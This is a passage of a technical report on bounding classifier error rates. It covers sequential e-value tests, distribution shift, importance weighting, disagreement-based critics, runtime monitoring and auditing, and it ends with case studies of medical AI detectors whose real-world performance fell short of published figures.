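Real data can replace the simulated cases if there is enough of it. The researcher treats the classifier's error rate on a very large labelled pool as R, repeatedly draws small sets from the pool, computes an estimate from each, and compares it with R. This preserves the real pattern of scores and errors. The result holds for that pool but may not hold for other data.

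### Averages over random splits

Published comparisons often use a weaker check. Ghandwani and colleagues, for example, report the average of δ over 100 random splits of one labelled set, which doesn't show how often δ is negative. Even a method that uses the calibration set's error rate as its estimate can pass this check. Every image has the same chance of landing in the calibration set, so δ averages zero over many splits. With their CIFAR-10 set sizes and a 15% error rate, δ on a single split has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points and is negative about half the time. The method's average δ over 100 splits has about an even chance of meeting the criterion δ ≥ 0.

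The splits are also far from independent, because two test sets of 8,000 images drawn from the same 10,000 share about 6,400 of them. The observed error rate therefore varies by only about 0.18 points from split to split, compared with 0.40 points across fresh test sets of that size. A researcher who treated the 100 results as independent would divide 0.18 by √100 and report a standard error of 0.018 points. But the average of the splits can be no more reliable than the error rate on all 10,000 images, which has a standard error of 0.36 points, twenty times as large. If those images happen to be easy, all the splits will tend to underestimate the error rate.

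For a method that needs no calibration labels, such as averaging the raw scores, the 100 splits add nothing, because their average converges on the gap for the whole set, which the researcher could compute once. For the other methods, the spread across splits is worth reporting because it shows how sensitive the estimate is to the choice of calibration images. Evidence that the estimate is conservative has to come from a one-sided test on held-out cases, with the number of independent cases stated, or from repeated draws out of a much larger pool. Dividing the 10,000 images into five separate blocks of 2,000 would at least give five independent results for a given classifier.

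The choice of training epoch may also have affected the sign of δ. For the networks they trained themselves, Ghandwani and colleagues reported results from the epoch with the lowest error rate. If they measured that rate on the images they later split, the observed error rate is slightly too low, and every method looks a little more conservative than it is.

### Testing while cases keep arriving

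An operator who receives new labels every week will want to repeat the test every week. The ordinary p-value isn't valid when the test is repeated this way, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. With ten equally spaced looks at the 5% level, the chance of refuting a correct estimate at some point is about 17%, and it rises with more looks.

The e-values introduced earlier solve the problem. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses them to test forecasts and notes that 1/E can serve as a cautious p-value. Independent e-values can be multiplied, which makes it easy to combine evidence from successive months.

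To test a stated rate of 1%, the operator can start with a value of 1 and bet that the true rate R is 2%. Each error multiplies the value by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each correct label multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If R is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, and if R is lower, the average is below 1. Either way, as with the betting bound, the value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check after every case and refute the estimate as soon as the value reaches 20.

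| Cases so far | Errors needed to refute 1% | Errors needed in a single test of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 34 | 29 |

The test requires the extra errors because the operator can check the results at any time and stop early if the classifier is poor. With 26 errors in 2,000 cases, the value is 0.13, so there is no evidence for an error rate of 2%.

An operator can confirm an estimate the same way, by betting on a lower rate. If the operator bets on 0.5%, each error halves the value and each correct label raises it by about 0.5%. The value reaches 20 after 595 cases without an error, or after 2,000 cases with 10 errors. A single test of fixed size needs 299 cases without an error, or allows up to 12 errors in 2,000 cases.

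Repeating the calculation for every possible stated rate gives a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each case. With 95% probability, all of them contain R at once. If the lower end rises above α̂, the operator has refuted the estimate, and if the upper end falls below α̂, the operator has confirmed it. (For both ends to hold together at 95%, each needs a threshold of 40 instead of 20.)

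*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) interprets an e-value that rises over time as a sign of a period of miscalibration, and a falling one as a sign that either the forecasts are calibrated or the kind of error has changed. The paper also sets a stricter threshold when several more forecasts are made before each outcome is known. For daily forecasts made seven days ahead, the threshold is about 106 instead of 20. A classifier that predicts every day whether a machine will fail within the week would need a similar adjustment, because the weeks it predicts overlap.

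## Does a conservative estimate stay conservative after deployment?

A test bounds the error rate for the population the test cases came from. That population can change after deployment, but the bound does not change with it. Whether an assessor can correct the bound, and with what data, depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

The inputs can change while the correct label for each input stays the same, which researchers call covariate shift. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes an algorithm for reading breast X-rays. Its performance came close to that of the usual double reading by radiologists on images from Siemens and GE machines, but was considerably worse on images from Philips machines. A clinic that switched to Philips machines would change its images but not which patients had cancer.

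The classes can also become more or less common. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports a test on emergency brain scans, 62.7% of which showed bleeding, and warns that this high share may have inflated the predictive values. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* pools published results for FDA-approved detectors and finds a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 95.8%. If 62.7% of scans showed bleeding, about 3% of such a detector's alarms would be false. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, found bleeding in only 4.5% of scans at a Stockholm hospital. At that rate, about half of the detector's alarms would be false.

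Finally, the correct labels can change. If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, the same patient record may need a different label. The inputs don't change, so a method that uses only unlabelled inputs cannot detect the new definition's effect.

### When hard cases become more common

DAIRET is a commercial program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) compared DAIRET's results with an eye specialist's grading of 1,051 patients at a hospital in northern Italy.

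| Specialist's grade | Patients | Errors by DAIRET | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 866 | 161 | 18.6% |
| Mild | 160 | 75 | 46.9% |
| Moderate | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| All patients | 1,051 | 236 | 22.5% |

The 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on the overall rate is 24.7%. The study excluded patients who already had a diagnosis of retinopathy, so a clinic that screened them too would see more mild cases. Suppose that mild cases make up 40% of its patients, that moderate cases stay at 2.4%, and that the error rate for each grade is unchanged. The overall error rate is then

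0.576 × 18.6% + 0.400 × 46.9% ≈ 29.5%.

The bound is now almost five points too low, although the original calculation was correct. The bound fails once mild cases exceed 23% of patients.

A larger test would have made this worse. With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, the bound would be 22.7% and would fail once mild cases exceeded 16%, barely above the study's 15.2%. Any protection the bound's margin gives against change is accidental.

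The clinic can recompute the rate if it knows the new mix of grades. It can also estimate how common retinopathy is from the share of patients DAIRET flags, without labels. In the study, DAIRET flagged 25.8% of all patients, 59.5% of those with retinopathy and 18.6% of those without. The share with retinopathy is therefore (25.8 − 18.6)/(59.5 − 18.6) = 17.6%, which matches the specialist's count. The method assumes that DAIRET still flags 59.5% of patients with retinopathy. At the clinic with more mild cases, DAIRET would flag a smaller share of them, and the formula would give 39% instead of the true 42%.

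### Weighting the old test cases

When the inputs change but their correct labels do not, an assessor can reuse the old test set by giving each case the weight

w(x) = frequency of x among new inputs/frequency of x among old inputs.

The estimate is the average of w(xᵢ) · eᵢ, where w(xᵢ) is the frequency of xᵢ among new inputs divided by its frequency among old inputs, and eᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label. Averaging over old inputs multiplies each term by the old frequency, which cancels the denominator of w(xᵢ) and leaves the error rate on new inputs.

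The car classifier made 49 errors on 9,800 clear images and 60 on 200 foggy ones. If the share of foggy images rises from 2% to 10%, each foggy image gets a weight of 5 and each clear one 0.92. The weighted error rate is then 3.45%, up from 1.1%.

This estimate is right on average if a given input is as likely to be misclassified as before, and if every kind of input that occurs in use had some chance of appearing in the old data. JAWS, the conformal method of Prinster and colleagues, needs the same two conditions and also assumes the weights are known.

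Large weights make the estimate unreliable. In the fog example, a weighted error can count as 5 instead of 1, so the Hoeffding margin is five times as wide. The 95% bound is then 9.6%, compared with the 4.2% obtained from the same data by bounding clear and foggy images separately. If the old test set had held only two foggy images among 10,000, each would have a weight of 500, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether the classifier got those two right. With a 30% error rate in fog, it would get both right about half the time, and the weighted estimate would then be about 0.45% instead of 3.45%.

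The true frequencies of photographs are unknown, so the assessor has to estimate the ratio from data. A common method is to train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a probability s of being new, the estimated ratio is s/(1 − s). A small error in s can change this ratio tenfold, since an increase in s from 0.99 to 0.999 raises it from 99 to 999. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the analyst knows it exactly. When old and new data differ too much for a single estimate, some researchers estimate the ratio in several smaller steps, an approach that *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) covers in its history of the field.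 None of these methods helps with inputs that the old data never included.

### A second classifier as critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the new error rate from unlabelled new inputs without estimating any ratios. For a classifier h and any other labelling rule h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy

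Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data.

If h′ is the true labelling rule, disagreement with it is simply error, so the new error rate equals the old one plus Δ(h, truth). The truth is unknown on the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a "critic" to agree with h on old data and disagree with it on new data, which makes Δ as large as possible. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true one. With probability at least 1 − β, the new error rate is then at most

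old observed error + measured Δ + √((n_old + 4n_new) · ln(1/β)/(2 · n_old · n_new)).

Suppose the classifier gets 5% of old cases wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old cases and 20% of new ones. With 5,000 cases of each kind and 99% confidence, the bound is 5% + 18% + 4.8%, or 27.8%.

The argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to choose labels that make the classifier fail, whereas the correct labels were not chosen for that purpose. But the critic is a linear function of the network's internal features or logits, so it may be unable to reproduce the classifier's true errors if the network has discarded the information that separates two kinds of object. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so checking it requires labels from the new data.

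The method was tested on 11 image datasets with many kinds of distribution shift and compared with four earlier predictors based on confidence scores. The table leaves out networks trained with domain-adversarial methods.

| Method | Error rate not understated | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% of cases | 10.6 points |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.5 points |
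| Confidence optimal transport | 25.6% | 6.9 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 points |
| Critic using logits | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
| Critic using all features | 100% | 28.1 points |

The earlier predictors understated the error rate in 70% to 88% of cases, by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. The shortfall grew with the true error rate, so the predictors were least reliable where caution mattered most. Rosenfeld and Garg also added a safety margin to these predictors, fitting it on all datasets but one and testing it on the remaining one. The adjusted predictors still missed the intended coverage and became less accurate than the critic.

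Domain-adversarial training makes the network represent old and new inputs similarly, so the critic has few differences to use. For those networks, the logit version was valid in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure from the assumption.

### A flaw in the critic's training

The bound is only as reliable as the search for the critic. The count of disagreements changes in jumps, so training can't maximise it by following its slope and uses a smooth substitute instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proves that the usual substitutes can miss the largest discrepancy when there are more than two categories, even with unlimited data. When they do, the measured Δ is too small and the bound is too low.

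The problem arises with inputs that are somewhat more common in the new data than in the old. Suppose a group of similar images makes up 20% of old inputs and 30% of new ones. A critic that disagrees with the classifier on all of them gains 30 points on new data and loses 20 on old, a net gain of ten, so it should disagree. With ten categories, however, Rosenfeld and Garg's objective rewards disagreement only if the ratio of old to new frequency is below 10/18, or 0.56. Here the ratio is 0.67, so the trained critic agrees and the bound is ten points lower than it should be.

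Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement part of the objective with −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic assigns to the classifier's own label. They reran the earlier experiments with the original code on 130 combinations of shift and model, and their version found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Its bounds also stayed closer to the stated confidence in most settings, but both versions' bounds exceeded the permitted failure rate when that rate was small.

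The new objective also has a weakness, as a short calculation (not in the paper) shows. For the same group of images, the objective is lowest when p = 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, regardless of how the critic divides the other 60%. If that 60% is spread evenly over the nine remaining categories, the classifier's label is still the critic's most probable one, so the critic agrees with the classifier and the ten points are lost again. The claim that the objective always finds the largest discrepancy therefore holds only if the critic's label is chosen differently, for example by taking the second most probable label whenever p is below 50%. The experiments suggest that the new version is better in practice, but a larger measured discrepancy doesn't prove that the estimate is large enough.

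### Monitoring the inputs

An operator can also watch for change while the classifier runs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check the intended conditions of use, monitors that flag statistically unusual inputs, and monitors that look for inputs likely to cause failures. SafeML is a well-known method for flagging statistical differences. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, describe the procedure:

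1. For each class in the training data, store the distribution of every input feature.
2. In use, collect a batch of unlabelled inputs and sort them by the labels that the classifier gives them.
3. For each class, measure the distance between the stored and the new distributions. One choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves.
4. If the distance is small, trust the classifier. If it is moderate, collect more data. If it is large, call in a person.

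Aslansefat and colleagues also convert the distances into accuracy estimates, which are not reliably conservative. On an artificial dataset, a linear classifier that could not represent the pattern was wrong 41% of the time on average. Five of the distances gave estimated error rates of only 1% to 25%. A sixth gave 85%, but it also gave 50% for a random forest that was almost never wrong. The linear classifier failed because its boundary had the wrong shape, which is hard to detect by comparing input distributions.

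*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2021), by Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, presents a version for images that ignores any distance that is not statistically significant. Their test on German traffic signs used batches of 15 images. With 15 values, the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 34 percentage points between the curves, so it can miss substantial changes. Safety experts must choose the thresholds for each distance, and the paper notes that no published standard defines them. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still calls threshold tuning a challenge. The method has nevertheless spread to tasks such as inspecting wind turbine blades, and *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) reports that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites it.

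Critics can also be used to detect harmful changes in data. Marchant and colleagues used their objective to do this on heart-disease records with five classes. With samples of ten unlabelled patients, the detector ranked a changed sample above an unchanged one 91% of the time, compared with 82% for the older objective.

When an alarm goes off, the operator should no longer rely on the old bound, but the alarm does not provide a new one. The old bound may also stop holding without an alarm, because the labels can change while the inputs stay the same.

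### Auditing a labelled sample

An operator can restore the guarantee by taking a random sample of cases from deployment and having them labelled by someone who has not seen the classifier's answers. If the operator audits 1,000 of last month's cases this way and finds 30 errors, the 95% upper bound on that month's error rate is about 4%, whichever kind of change has occurred. The sample must include cases that the classifier cleared, and the usual requirements of independence and correct labels still apply.

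Labels are expensive, so the operator may want to audit difficult cases more often. Weighting works well here because the operator sets the sampling rates and so knows the weights exactly. If the audit takes one in ten low-confidence cases and one in a hundred of the others, each audited low-confidence case has a weight of 10 and each of the other audited cases has a weight of 100.

An audit's result applies to the period it sampled, so extending it to next month requires either assuming that conditions are stable or auditing again. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats monitoring after deployment as a running test of whether the current risk exceeds the level measured before deployment, with a limit on the rate of false alarms. As with other sequential tests, that limit protects the operator from needless shutdowns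 but does not ensure that the test catches a harmful change in time.

### Software updates and deliberate attacks

An updated classifier is a new classifier, so the count of errors and successes starts again. There is one useful exception. The new version can be wrong only where the old version was wrong or where the two give different labels, so

new version's error rate ≤ old version's error rate + rate at which their labels differ.

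Measuring how often the old and new versions disagree requires no labels. If the old version has a current bound of 1%, and the two versions agree on all 3,000 recent inputs drawn independently, the new version's error rate is at most 1.1%, with at least 90% confidence overall. This method suits small repairs, but after a full retraining the two versions may disagree on several per cent of inputs, and only a fresh test can give a low bound.

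A bound on the error rate applies to inputs from a fixed distribution, but attackers look for inputs the classifier gets wrong and change their choice when the operator responds. A classifier with a 1% error rate on ordinary inputs may be wrong on nearly all of an attacker's. Marchant and colleagues altered up to half of the new inputs to widen the gap between the bound and the true error rate. Their critic still found larger discrepancies than older critics did, but they caution that the assumption behind the bound may not hold under such conditions. Claims about deliberate attacks need a separate argument about what attackers can do.

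### Stated and realised error rates in hospitals

Recent medical studies show how far performance in use can differ from published figures. Järlevi and colleagues ran three commercial detectors of brain haemorrhage on the same 3,902 scans, 176 of which showed bleeding. The best, made by Aidoc, missed 9.7% of the haemorrhages, close to the 9.3% implied by the pooled results for approved detectors. The other two missed 36.4% and 38.6%, about four times as many.

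An overall error rate would not have shown this. The pooled figures give an expected error rate of 4.4% at the Stockholm hospital, and the worst detector was wrong on exactly 4.4% of the scans because it raised fewer false alarms. The pooled figures come from many products and are not the makers' own claims for these three. The comparison therefore shows that an approved detector can fall far below the published average, but it does not prove that any maker misstated its results.

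Reviews find a smaller gap on average. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, which covers 45 studies, found that sensitivity was 7.0% to 8.1% lower in practice than on benchmarks. If sensitivity fell by that much from 90%, the share of missed haemorrhages would rise from 10% to about 17%. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* also found lower performance in studies that followed patients forward in time than in studies of old records.

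A deployed service can miss cases that its classifier never receives. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an Aidoc tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons. The tool missed 11 of the 32 patients with clots whose scans it analysed (34%). But it did not analyse 21% of eligible scans, in many cases because of a routing fault. Those scans included three more patients with clots, so the service as a whole missed 14 of 35 (40%). With so few patients, the 95% interval runs from 24% to 58%. The true rate may be higher, because the study relied on the original radiology reports and could not count clots that both the radiologists and the tool had missed.

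In another case, the developer's figure held up. Epic Systems supplies American hospitals with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the first version missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis at one large hospital. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for its replacement. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured 0.82 to 0.92 on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

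However, AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often it misclassifies them. The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so neither could safely use the other's threshold. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. AUROC also depends on the unit of counting. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 for the same model when they counted each patient once by the highest score, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction.

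Many devices have little clinical evidence to compare with their performance after deployment. RAPS (2025), an organisation for regulatory professionals, reported that clinical performance studies were available for only 55.9% of 903 AI devices when the FDA cleared them. HealthDay (2026) reported that 2.5% of 1,357 cleared devices had links to registered prospective trials. A hospital that buys a device without such evidence may have to produce the first reliable error rate itself, by auditing the device's results on its own patients.
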